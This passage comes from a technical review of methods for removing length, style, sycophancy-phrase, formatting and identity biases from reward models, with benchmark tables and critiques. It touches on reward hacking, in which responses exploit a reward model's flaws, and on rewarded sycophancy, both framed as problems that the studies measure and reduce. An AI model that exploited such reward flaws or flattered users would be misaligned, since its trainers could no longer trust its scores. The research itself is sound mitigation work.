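| GRM, locally weighted regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX, no edit | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX, locally weighted regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
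| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

A correction that removes the style bonus has to lower Easy accuracy, but the study treats a drop as a drawback and counts it in CIRM's favour that Easy accuracy barely moved. Easy accuracy held up mostly because CIRM left the bias in place. CIRM reduced the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy from 41.0 points to 38.6 in GRM, and the gap grew slightly in FsfairX.

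Locally weighted regression removed nearly all of the gap in GRM but lowered Normal accuracy by 1.3 points. In FsfairX it overcorrected, and the model scored the plainer style higher. The fixed length penalty removed less of the gap in GRM, but in FsfairX it raised Hard accuracy by 10 points and Normal accuracy by 1.4.

On RewardBench, the length corrections again helped FsfairX more than CIRM did. They raised its overall accuracy from 86.7 percent to 89.7 and 90.1, compared with 86.8 under CIRM. When the preferred response was shorter, accuracy rose from 77.9 percent to 85.1 with the penalty and 86.0 with the regression, but only to 78.0 with CIRM. When the preferred response was longer, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points with both length corrections and rose by 0.1 with CIRM.

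One advantage of CIRM is that it can, in principle, target several signals at once. The study's stronger evidence for CIRM comes from language models trained on preferences labelled by the edited reward models. On these two benchmarks, however, a developer concerned about length would have done better with the simpler corrections, provided they checked for overshoot.

### Editing the reward head along a covariance

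Liu and colleagues' method, BiasReducer, is a close relative of LEACE that edits only the reward head. It first learns a number z that tracks a chosen attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, from the activation. The training signals are measured differences between responses and controlled rewrites. It then computes C, the covariance between the activation and z, and changes the head's weights to

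w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C

At λ = 1 this is an orthogonal projection along C, and the reward has zero covariance with z on the data used to fit it. LEACE satisfies the same condition but subtracts a multiple of Σ⁻¹C, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. By the result in the theory section, this would make the smallest possible mean squared change to the reward. BiasReducer doesn't use Σ⁻¹, so its results show what erasing the covariance can achieve, but not whether LEACE's smaller change would preserve more accuracy.

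Liu and colleagues compared editing along C with editing along the direction that their autoencoder's decoder assigns to the same attribute. Editing one attribute along the decoder's direction raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, averaged over five reward models. Editing along C raised it by 6.2 points on RM-Bench's Hard split, 15.7 on the human votes where style conflicts with the preferred answer, and 6.0 on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias. The difference fits the theory, in which the covariance determines what a linear predictor can use.

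Combining edits for several attributes increased the gains to 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The better of two corrections based on further training gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points. For each new set of prompts, BiasReducer edits the attributes that the original scores depend on most. Identifying these attributes requires the responses but not the correct preferences.

Large gains on the Hard split again call for caution, because turning a style bonus into a penalty would also produce them. To avoid excessive edits, BiasReducer selects, for each attribute, the λ that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by no more than a set amount. This limits the damage, but the held-out pairs come from the same Skywork data as the training pairs and share their bias towards style. Part of the allowed drop in accuracy therefore comes from losing shortcuts that the developer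 wanted to remove. Using λ = 1 throughout instead of the tuned strengths gave a larger gain on the Hard split (7.7 points instead of 6.2) but smaller gains on the other two benchmarks.

*HARVE* (2026) also edits the reward head without training, but it removes a whole subspace of directions associated with reward hacking, where responses score highly by exploiting the reward model's flaws. Across eight reward models, it outperformed fine-tuning on the kinds of hacking it targeted and largely preserved accuracy on RM-Bench. Removing the full subspace worked better than removing only the style-related part or the parts specific to one category of hacking. Successfully removing a single named signal may therefore still leave much of a reward model's exploitable behaviour in place.

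## Experiments that train reward models to be invariant

Training a reward model to ignore a signal usually weakens the bias, and in most published tests general accuracy holds steady or rises. The main exception is a test on film reviews, where one form of independence penalty cut the bias by two thirds but accuracy was only about 60 percent on a two-way choice.

Most of these methods don't train on counterfactuals, although researchers often describe them as causal. The causal reward model of Wang and colleagues and the newer methods DIR, CARD and CausalRM all learn from ordinary responses. The first three penalise dependence on a measured signal, while CausalRM doesn't need the signal to be measured. RewardExplainer does train on counterfactuals, which it creates by editing responses.

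### A planted phrase

Wang and colleagues tested their penalty on sycophancy using prompts that each contained a question and the user's tentative answer, which was always correct. In the training data, they put "Yes, you are right." before 80 percent of the preferred responses and 20 percent of the rejected ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the preferred responses, trained reward models from the fine-tuned model, and used each reward model to train a policy. The dataset had only 1,727 examples, so they added general dialogue data to the fine-tuning.

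They then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67 percent of prompts. The unconditional penalty, which compares all responses that have the phrase with all that lack it, lowered this to 62.64 percent. The conditional penalty, which makes the same comparison separately within preferred responses and within rejected responses, lowered it to 19.78 percent.

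The theory predicts this order. The phrase has the same 80/20 relation to quality that length had in the earlier example, so a perfect reward would score responses with the phrase higher on average, and the unconditional penalty would penalize it for that. Here the preferred response was also the correct one, so grouping responses by preference also grouped them by quality, and a perfect reward would incur no conditional penalty. Human annotators' choices reflect their biases as well as quality, so this advantage would be smaller with human labels.

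The measure can make a small change look large, because a prompt no longer counts if even one of its 50 responses lacks the phrase. Under the conditional penalty, the phrase could therefore have appeared in between 20 and 98 percent of all responses.

There is also no figure for how often the policy used the phrase before reinforcement learning. An invariant reward neither favors nor penalizes the phrase, so reinforcement learning should leave its rate where fine-tuning had set it. If that rate was 80 percent for every prompt, all 50 responses would contain the phrase for only about one prompt in 70,000. After reinforcement learning, all 50 contained it for 19.78 percent of prompts. Training would have made the phrase more common on those prompts, even if it became rarer overall.

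The user was always right, so the phrase was always true. The test shows whether a stock phrase affects a reward model's scores, but not whether the model rewards agreement with a mistaken user.

### Length and concept bias

Wang and colleagues tested length using the AlpacaFarm preference data. They trained 60 policies with penalised reward models, varying the number of length bins, the weight of the penalty and how far the policy could move from its starting point. They compared these with 56 policies trained on an ordinary reward model, most with an explicit deduction for length. The policies trained with penalised reward models generally won more comparisons against the starting model than the others did.

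They also had the reward models rank 50 responses to each prompt. As the penalty weight increased from 0.1 to 100, shorter responses ranked higher. The penalty therefore works in the intended direction, but these rankings cannot show at what weight the models switch from preferring long answers to preferring short ones.

Their third test concerned concept bias, a tendency to predict a label from a topic. They took Yelp business reviews, IMDB film reviews and Amazon shoe reviews, and kept only the positive reviews that mentioned a chosen concept, such as food. In the prompt, they asked for the review's sentiment, and the two responses were the correct and incorrect labels.

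The table gives results for the policies trained with each reward model. A positive bias means that mentioning the concept pushes the prediction towards "positive", and zero means no effect. Accuracy is for reviews that mention the concept.

| Concept | Bias: ordinary | Bias: unconditional | Bias: conditional | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: unconditional | Accuracy: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
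| Price (Yelp) | 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 | 71.5 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| Service (Yelp) | −15.5 | −3.6 | −0.6 | 71.4 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| Food (Yelp) | 7.3 | −0.9 | 0.7 | 67.5 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
| Music (IMDB) | 13.5 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 55.7 |
| Acting (IMDB) | −20.9 | −13.2 | −7.7 | 71.8 | 86.2 | 60.6 |
| Comedy (IMDB) | 20.1 | 12.4 | 8.0 | 75.8 | 89.5 | 56.4 |
| Size (Amazon) | −4.1 | −1.6 | −2.4 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 85.9 |
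| Colour (Amazon) | 15.5 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 72.5 | 70.4 | 80.7 |
| Style (Amazon) | −10.2 | −1.5 | −0.7 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 80.6 |

On the film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the average size of the bias from 18.2 to 6.2 but lowered average accuracy from 73.9 to 57.6 percent. On reviews that did not mention the concept, accuracy fell from 74.4 to 60.6 percent. A classifier that guessed at random would score 50 percent and show no bias, so part of the reduction in bias may come from the classifier getting worse. The unconditional penalty left more of the bias, 11.7 on average, but raised accuracy to 88 percent. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to later work. They gave the conditional penalty a weight of 0.3 on the film reviews and 0.1 on the other two datasets, so 0.3 may have been too high.

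The conditional penalty left a smaller bias than the unconditional one in eight of the nine rows, and the design of the test helps to explain why. Suppose a reward model gives "positive" a score of 1 and "negative" a score of −1 when a review mentions food, and does the reverse when it does not. This model is as biased as possible. But every review comes with both labels, so half of the scores are 1 and half are −1 whether or not the review mentions food, and the unconditional penalty is zero. The conditional penalty is above zero because, among the preferred responses, those to negative reviews that mention food score −1, while those to reviews that don't mention food all score 1.

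This makes it hard to attribute the unconditional penalty's large gains on Yelp to invariance. The ordinary baseline is also weak, since an 8-billion-parameter model should correctly classify the sentiment of far more than 70 percent of reviews. Differences in how well training went probably explain some of the improvement in both columns.

### Hiding which response is longer

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalise mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their method, DIR, labels each training pair with b, which is 1 if the preferred response is the longer one and 0 otherwise. A small classifier predicts b from the difference between the two activations,

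Δh = h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)

and the penalty is an estimated upper bound on the mutual information between b and Δh:

mean of log q(b | Δh) − mean of log q(b′ | Δh)

q is the probability the classifier assigns to a label, and b′ is the label of a randomly chosen pair. Suppose the labels are balanced and the classifier always assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9. The first mean is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11. The second is the average of ln 0.9 and ln 0.1, about −1.20, so the penalty is 1.10. If the activations contain no information about the label and the classifier always assigns a probability of 0.5, the penalty is zero.

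DIR alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails. This is a form of adversarial training, so a newly trained classifier may still recover the signal, as Elazar and Goldberg warned.

DIR has the advantage of comparing two responses to the same prompt, so a difference between trivia questions and essay questions cannot satisfy or violate its penalty, as it can when bins pool responses from different prompts. But DIR shares a weakness with the conditional penalty. If annotators like length, a longer response can win with a smaller lead in quality than a shorter one needs. A reward that measured quality perfectly would then give longer winners smaller margins, and DIR would penalize it.

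Li and colleagues object that the maximum mean discrepancy penalty forces preferred and rejected responses towards the same distribution of scores. This misdescribes Wang and colleagues' method, which compares responses across length bins and, in its conditional version, never compares preferred responses with rejected ones. DIR's sycophancy test omits the penalty because the code for the penalty was not public.

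#### Results for length and a planted phrase

On RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length was 0.533 for an ordinary reward model trained on the Skywork data and 0.468 for DIR. DIR had the lowest correlation of the methods compared, but the reduction is modest. A second experiment is more informative. Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to 40 percent of another preference set, HelpSteer3, and within that part they put it in the preferred response 70 percent of the time.

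| Penalty | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 72.8 | 39.9 | 0.481 |
| Length | 88.7 | 72.4 | 44.3 | 0.424 |
| Length and phrase | 88.0 | 75.1 | 46.9 | 0.445 |

With both penalties, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from 49 points to 41 and Normal accuracy rose by 2.3 points, so the penalties partly corrected the bias with no sign of damage. Using both reduced the gap more than the length penalty alone did, even though the correlation with length was slightly higher, so that correlation is a poor measure of style bias here.

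In another test, the second penalty did make the first less effective. Li and colleagues put the planted phrase before rejected responses and measured how often the reward model still chose the better response. The ordinary model was right 82.6 percent of the time, DIR with only the phrase penalty 88.6 percent, and DIR with both penalties 84.4 percent. When 80 percent of the training data contained the phrase, the corresponding figures were 79.7, 86.2 and 85.1 percent, so adding the second penalty lowered accuracy by 1.1 points instead of 4.2.

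An invariant reward model should be equally accurate with and without the phrase. In one condition, 80 percent of the data included the phrase, which was added to the rejected response 70 percent of the time. The ordinary model's accuracy was 82.3 percent on clean pairs and 90.7 percent on pairs whose rejected response had the phrase. DIR was more accurate on both, at 88.0 and 92.2 percent, but it apparently still treated the phrase as evidence of a bad response, about half as strongly as the ordinary model did.

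#### Results for formatting

Li and colleagues planted a formatting bias in a set of 71,600 preference pairs by adding about 2 percent more, in which both responses had the same content and the label falsely favoured the version with bold text or a list. An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred bold text in 89.0 percent of comparisons and lists in 92.5 percent. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2 and 52.0 percent. Leaving out the false pairs worked about as well, giving 49.0 and 52.5 percent.

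The effect on general accuracy is harder to interpret. Averaged over the four categories of RewardBench, accuracy was 84.5 percent for the ordinary model, 88.7 percent for DIR and 78.4 percent for the model trained without the false pairs. Removing a small number of wrong labels should not lower accuracy by six points. If runs can differ that much for other reasons, DIR's gain of four points may not come from the penalty either. DIR also lost 5.3 points in one category while gaining 6.5 to 8.7 in the others.

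The classifier can use real signs of quality to predict which response is longer, so a high enough penalty weight removes those signs as well. Li and colleagues varied the weight and found a trade-off between learning preferences and removing bias.

### Splitting the activation

CausalRM, the factored reward model of Yang and colleagues, splits the activation into a causal part of 128 numbers and a non-causal part of 512. The reward head takes only the causal part as input, and an adversary removes preference information from the non-causal part. Training also requires the two parts together to reproduce the original activation, and it pushes each part towards a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information that part can carry.

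The method adds little to the cost of training, at 6.5 hours instead of 6.2 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

The next table gives accuracy on preference pairs from the same sources as the training data and on pairs from other sources. GoalRM trains activations to represent how well a response is progressing towards its goal. InfoRM limits how much information the activation can hold but does not split it.

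| Reward model | Mathematics, same sources | Mathematics, other sources | Dialogue, same source | Dialogue, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 83.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 60.7 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 59.8 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 |

CausalRM gained between 1.7 and 2.6 points over the ordinary model. Its averages varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points over three runs, so the gains are unlikely to be chance. But CausalRM did worse on the harder competition problems in the MATH set, scoring 58.4 percent compared with the ordinary model's 60.2.

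#### Resistance to an unnamed signal

Yang and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80 percent of the preferred responses and 20 percent of the rejected ones in the dialogue data. They call this sycophantic bias, although the phrase doesn't express agreement with the user's views. In the test data, they added it to both preferred and rejected responses with a probability of 30 percent.

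| Reward model | Does training use a label for the phrase? | Same source (%) | Other sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| GoalRM | No | 62.2 | 56.9 |
| InfoRM | No | 66.8 | 57.3 |
| ODIN | Yes | 66.7 | 57.5 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy penalty | Yes | 67.1 | 57.9 |
| CausalRM | No | 70.6 | 61.2 |

ODIN is a 2024 method that trains one reward head for quality and another for the unwanted signal. If the phrase was added to each response independently, 42 percent of test pairs had it in only one response. A model that always chose the response with the phrase in those pairs, and had the ordinary model's usual accuracy on the rest, would score about 62 percent on the same source. The ordinary model scored 59.2 percent, which suggests that it chose the response with the phrase in almost all of those pairs.

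CausalRM's success here is surprising, because a limit on information should favour keeping a feature as compact and predictive as this phrase. When only one response in a training pair had the phrase, that response was preferred about 16 times in 17, again assuming independence.

Yang and colleagues' ablations, which removed one component at a time, show which parts helped but not why. InfoRM's limit on information accounts for 7.6 of the 11.4 points gained on the same source. Removing the adversary from CausalRM reduced accuracy by 3.3 points. Removing both information limits reduced it to 46.0 percent, below chance.

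The paper's theorem on when the causal part can be recovered doesn't cover this training procedure. It assumes data from several environments that differ only in their spurious features, and a causal part whose distribution is the same in all of them, but the training uses no such environments. Robustness to one phrase is therefore encouraging evidence about that phrase, and a developer would need to test other signals separately.

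#### Length and the final answer

To test sensitivity to length, Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred mathematics solutions by length and computed the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards. It was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the maximum mean discrepancy penalty, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.14 for InfoRM. Using only preferred solutions keeps quality fairly constant, but each group mixes solutions to different problems. A reward model with a low standard deviation could therefore still prefer longer solutions to the same problem.

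A reward model that responded to nothing would also produce a flat curve, so the researchers ran an opposite test with real counterfactuals. They changed only the final answer of a solution, using 100 pairs in each direction from each of seven data sets.

| Reward model | Score falls when the answer becomes wrong (%) | Score rises when the answer becomes right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.0 | 63.7 |
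| GoalRM | 70.1 | 70.9 |
| InfoRM | 29.1 | 27.6 |
| CausalRM | 86.1 | 86.6 |

This is the strongest evidence for CausalRM, because it was both more invariant to length and more sensitive to correctness. InfoRM's result shows that a method can score reasonably well on ordinary preference pairs and still miss the most important part of a solution.

Training too strongly for invariance lowers accuracy here as well. Accuracy on mathematics was stable for adversary weights between 0.01 and 0.1 but fell at 0.2. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to suppression of the preference signal.

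### Learning the independent part first

CARD, the method of Ng and colleagues, splits each text into two sets of variables before reward training. An encoder built on BERT produces the two sets, and a decoder built on GPT-2 reconstructs the text from them. A penalty based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion keeps one set independent of the measured signal. A small network then learns the reward from that set alone.

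The researchers compared CARD with an ordinary reward model and with the penalty of Wang and colleagues, both trained as small networks on BERT's representations. For sycophancy, they planted "Yes, you are right." so that it usually accompanied correct answers in training, then varied how often it did in the test data. For concept bias, they trained on shoe reviews in which positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, then varied that link in the test data. The table gives accuracy in the worst test condition.

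| Reward model | Sycophancy | Concept bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Independence penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In the concept test, the ordinary model did much worse than guessing because it had learned to treat colour as a sign of a positive review. The penalty barely helped. CARD did better than guessing, but 60 percent accuracy is still poor for deciding whether a shoe review is positive.

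The theory suggests that this result arose because CARD keeps only what is independent of the signal, and in these training data sentiment was apparently perfectly correlated with the concept. A model that met the independence requirement perfectly would have discarded sentiment too and scored 50 percent. CARD may have kept some accuracy only because it met the requirement imperfectly.

An ablation separates the effect of CARD's new encoder from the effect of discarding variables. In the worst condition, a reward model trained on both sets of variables scored 0.55, and one trained on only the independent variables scored 0.60. The ordinary model scored 0.31, so most of the improvement came from the encoder. Discarding the dependent variables also reduced the average bias measure from 0.42 to 0.15.

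### Training on constructed pairs

Another approach adds training pairs that break the link between signal and preference. Yang and colleagues describe RRM, a method from 2024, as using augmented data to remove artefacts that do not depend on the context. An example would be a style that earns a high score whatever the question. Srivastava and colleagues introduced Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). Ng and colleagues describe it as using augmentation to separate quality from style.

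What a model learns from such data depends on the kind of pair:

- **A tie between versions of equal quality** teaches invariance.
- **A preference between versions that differ only in quality** teaches sensitivity. The edited mathematics answers that Yang and colleagues used for testing could serve as training pairs of this kind.
- **A preference for a good response over a worse one with the signal added** teaches the model that the signal should not outweigh quality.

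RewardExplainer corrects a reward model using only pairs in which the rejected response was edited to add a bias. He et al. take human preference pairs from the Skywork data, leave the preferred response unchanged, and use GPT-4o to edit the rejected one so that it shows a bias their explainer found, such as padding or polished wording. They discard edits that fail to add the bias or that make the rejected response as good as the preferred one, then fine-tune the reward model on the remaining pairs with the usual preference loss.

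Training on these pairs can turn a reward model's bonus for the bias into a penalty. Suppose the preferred response leads by d points on quality and the bias adds s points to the rejected response. The loss is −log σ(d − s), which keeps falling as s drops below zero. Labelling two responses that differ only in the bias as a tie would stop the adjustment at s = 0. Adding the bias to preferred responses just as often would also remove the incentive to penalise it.

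As a valuable control, He and colleagues fine-tuned each reward model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench tests a reward model's resistance to responses that exploit its flaws, and JudgeBench measures its general ability to judge responses.

| Reward model | Further training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
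| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Edited pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Edited pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Edited pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The edited pairs gave the best result on both bias benchmarks for all three models, but ordinary pairs produced 60 to 71 percent of the gain on RewardHackBench. The case for editing is stronger on JudgeBiasBench, where ordinary pairs produced about a third of FsfairX's gain and a fifth of RM-Mistral's. Skywork, the newest of the three models, improved by only about one point on each benchmark. Changes in general ability ranged from −1.3 to +1.7 points.

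The results by category don't match the biases that the edits targeted. RM-Mistral's accuracy rose most on off-topic responses, from 47.4 to 74.3 percent, although none of the six biases involved going off topic. Ordinary pairs produced most of that gain too. In the style category, which is closest to the polished wording and padding in the edits, edited pairs never did better than ordinary ones. The benefit of edited pairs was clearer on sycophancy, where they raised RM-Mistral's accuracy from 77.6 to 78.6 percent, while ordinary pairs lowered it to 72.4.

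### Training compared with erasure

None of these training studies compares its method with erasing the same signal from the activations of an already trained reward model. The closest comparison is in CARD, where removing dependent variables from the representation worked better than an independence penalty. But CARD learns its representation from scratch, so its result is weak evidence of how well a projection would work on an existing one.

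Two of the erasure studies, BiasReducer and HARVE, included further training as a baseline, and editing outperformed it in both. Those results depend on the training data as well as the method. For example, in the RewardExplainer study's control, the same amount of fine-tuning raised FsfairX's JudgeBiasBench score by 2.5 or 7.8 points, depending on the training pairs.

The effects of projection and training on accuracy are also hard to compare. Fein and colleagues measured the same reward model before and after each projection, so their average loss of about one point comes from the projection alone. Most of the training studies compare two separately trained models, so the difference also includes chance and everything else the new objective changed. CausalRM's gain in accuracy, for instance, may come partly from better regularisation, which would help even on data without a spurious signal.

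A fairer test would start with one reward model and use the same paired rewrites to fit a projection for one version and as ties in further training for another. A third version, given ordinary fine-tuning, would serve as the control. New rewrites would show how much bias each version retained, and edits to correctness, like those in the CausalRM study, would show whether that version had also become less sensitive to quality.

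## Fairness studies: removing identity signals

Identity can reach a reward model through the prompt or the response. A user may state their gender, race or age in the prompt, or reveal it with a name, and a response may describe its author or use a dialect. The route matters because a name in the prompt doesn't change the ranking of answers if it shifts all their scores equally, while a dialect that lowers one answer's score by 0.3 points can change which one ranks first. A name does change rankings if it affects what kind of answer scores well, for example if a warm tone raises the score only when the user is a woman.

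### Stated identity in the response

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put short sentences such as "I am a woman." in front of responses and measured how the reward models' scores changed. They trained some of the models on comments from Reddit advice forums, using upvotes to tell which comment readers preferred.

One model, built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal advice forum, agreed with readers on 79 percent of pairs. Given two copies of the same comment, it preferred the copy prefixed with "I am a woman." to the copy without a prefix 98.8 percent of the time. Much of that effect is unrelated to gender, because the model also preferred "I am a man." to no prefix 93.0 percent of the time. In the more informative direct comparison, it preferred "I am a woman." to "I am a man." 90.5 percent of the time.

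Because a win rate does not show whether the bonus is large enough to outweigh quality, Kumar and colleagues also added prefixes to the better and worse comments in each pair.

| Prefix on the better comment | Prefix on the worse comment | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I am a woman." | −18.0 |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | −9.2 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | −0.1 |
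| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | +5.8 |
| "I am a woman." | None | +9.0 |

Accuracy hardly changed when both comments had the same prefix, so the extra sentence did not impair the model in general. Swapping "man" and "woman" between the two comments changed accuracy by 15 points. A similar model trained on a human resources forum scored a better comment from a "man" above a worse one from a "woman" only 47.1 percent of the time, which is below chance.

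The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on Reddit comments favoured "woman" over "man" and usually "black" over "white". Models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, whose responses came from language models, preferred no prefix and tended to favour "white" over "black". The underlying language models had different preferences before reward training, and training on the same data made those preferences similar. Kumar and colleagues therefore attribute the bias mainly to the preference data.

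To fix this, they added three copies of each training pair with randomly chosen prefixes and the original preference label, so that the prefixes in these copies gave no information about which response won. After retraining, prefixes affected accuracy much less, preferences between the gender prefixes fell close to zero, and accuracy on unmodified pairs stayed about the same. Training with race prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though by less. The retrained models also clearly preferred responses with no prefix, which the original models trained on Reddit comments had ranked lowest. The random choice of prefixes does not explain this preference. This form of counterfactual training is easy because adding a sentence leaves the rest of the response unchanged, but dialect can't be changed with such a simple edit.

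### Dialect

African American Language is a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used existing rules for grammar and pronunciation to translate the prompts and responses of 1,843 RewardBench examples into it. For example, the rules turn "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?" One reward model preferred a refusal when given the original question, but preferred a response that gave a PIN when given the translation.

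All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated pairs, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 12 of them. Both responses in each pair are in the same dialect, so raising every score in that dialect by the same amount would not change the accuracy. Erasure guarantees equal average rewards for the two dialects, but not equal accuracy.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of each response before and after automatic translation. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant preference. Neither test is conclusive, because the human-written texts were mostly social media posts, which the models scored without a prompt, and the automatic translations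 may read awkwardly. Linguistics students who speak the dialect had rated the output of the pronunciation rules at 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Scoring responses with equally frequent changes that belong to no dialect would show how much of the penalty is for awkwardness.

The reward models also favoured replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language. Whether this is a fault depends on what speakers of the dialect want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers found a chatbot less trustworthy and less suited to its role when it used the dialect than when it used standard English. If the translations preserve the meaning, the loss of accuracy is a fault whichever reply speakers prefer.

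### Identity in the prompt

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed only the user's race or gender in requests where it should not matter, then scored the same response to both versions with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. On average, a response scored 0.243 points higher when the user was described as white rather than Black, and 0.236 points higher when the user was described as male rather than female.

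Most of this shift applies to every response, so it does not affect rankings within a prompt. But part of it depends on which prompt the response was written for. Being scored under the white prompt raised the reward by 0.331 points for responses written for that prompt and by only 0.153 points for responses written for the Black prompt. Half the difference, about 0.09 points, is a bonus for matching the prompt. For gender, the bonus is about 0.15 points. This bonus can change rankings, and it rewards a policy for answering the two groups differently.

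Linear erasure is poorly suited to this problem. A difference-of-means projection fitted to these prompts would remove the average shift of 0.24 points, which is harmless for ranking. The matching bonus cancels out of the difference in means when every response is scored under both prompts, so the projection is not guaranteed to reduce it.

### Predicting professions from biographies

The standard fairness test for erasure uses a classifier instead of a reward model. The classifier predicts a person's profession from a short biography, and researchers compare its true-positive rates for women and men. For nurses, this rate is the share of actual nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses. Researchers combine the gaps across professions by taking their root mean square, so gaps of 10, −10 and 30 points give an overall gap of about 19 points.

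In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's final activations and used a linear classifier to predict the profession.

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Gap in true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 79.3 | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3 | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1 | 0.158 |

Erasure cut the gap by more than half and lowered accuracy by 2 points. Refitting the classifier on the edited activations recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but reversed about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap. The gap can return because gender can be linearly hidden across all biographies and still be readable within one profession. A developer who erases identity from a finished reward model would normally keep the reward head, which resembles the more favourable second row. Retraining the head could undo much of the benefit.

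Ravfogel and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by fitting each round of null-space projection to a single profession. They report that this made classification fairer, but warn that hiding gender does not in general equalise error rates. When Belrose and colleagues compared methods on the same biographies, LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit, while null-space projection did not.

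Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE, which preserves the activations' covariance with the task label, on a simpler version of the task, deciding whether a biography describes a professor. They made gender and profession increasingly correlated in the training data, then tested on data where the two were unrelated. As the correlation grew, SPLINCE kept higher accuracy than LEACE, both overall and for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy. They measured accuracy in each group rather than the gap in true-positive rates, so their results are not directly comparable with those in the table. They also refitted the classifier with a penalty on large weights. Without that penalty, the two methods would have given identical predictions.

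### Why equal average scores can leave unequal error rates

Suppose 40 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men in a set of biographies are nurses. A classifier's scores average 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and it labels anyone who scores above 0.5 a nurse. If the scores are normally distributed, it finds 95 percent of the nurses of either gender. The average score is 0.4 for women and 0.1 for men because more of the women are nurses. Lowering every woman's score by 0.3 equalises the averages, but the classifier then finds only 75 percent of the female nurses, compared with 95 percent of the male ones.

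LEACE reduced the gap on real biographies because the original classifier relied heavily on gender. Erasure lowered the correlation between a profession's share of women and the classifier's advantage for women in that profession from 0.867 to 0.392. The classifier still tended to recognise women more readily in mostly female professions, even though erasure had equalised the average scores.

For a reward model, the closest equivalent of an error rate is how often it scores a worse answer above a better one, measured separately for each group of users. A developer needs quality labels within each group to measure this, but can check average rewards without them.

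### An independence penalty over 60 demographic groups

Wang and colleagues applied their independence penalty to identity in Anthropic's dialogue data. They kept the 35,567 examples that contained a term from a long list of demographic words, sorted the terms into 60 groups, and used 90 percent of the examples for training. The penalty compares rewards across all 1,770 pairs of groups. Each group has about 530 training examples on average.

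They trained policies with the resulting reward models and tested them on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to prioritise a patient for a kidney transplant. The explicit version states the person's identity, and the implicit version suggests it, for example through a name. The table shows how strongly each attribute affected the decision, where zero means no effect.

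| Policy | Explicit gender | Explicit race | Explicit age | Implicit gender | Implicit race | Implicit age | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.121 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.084 |
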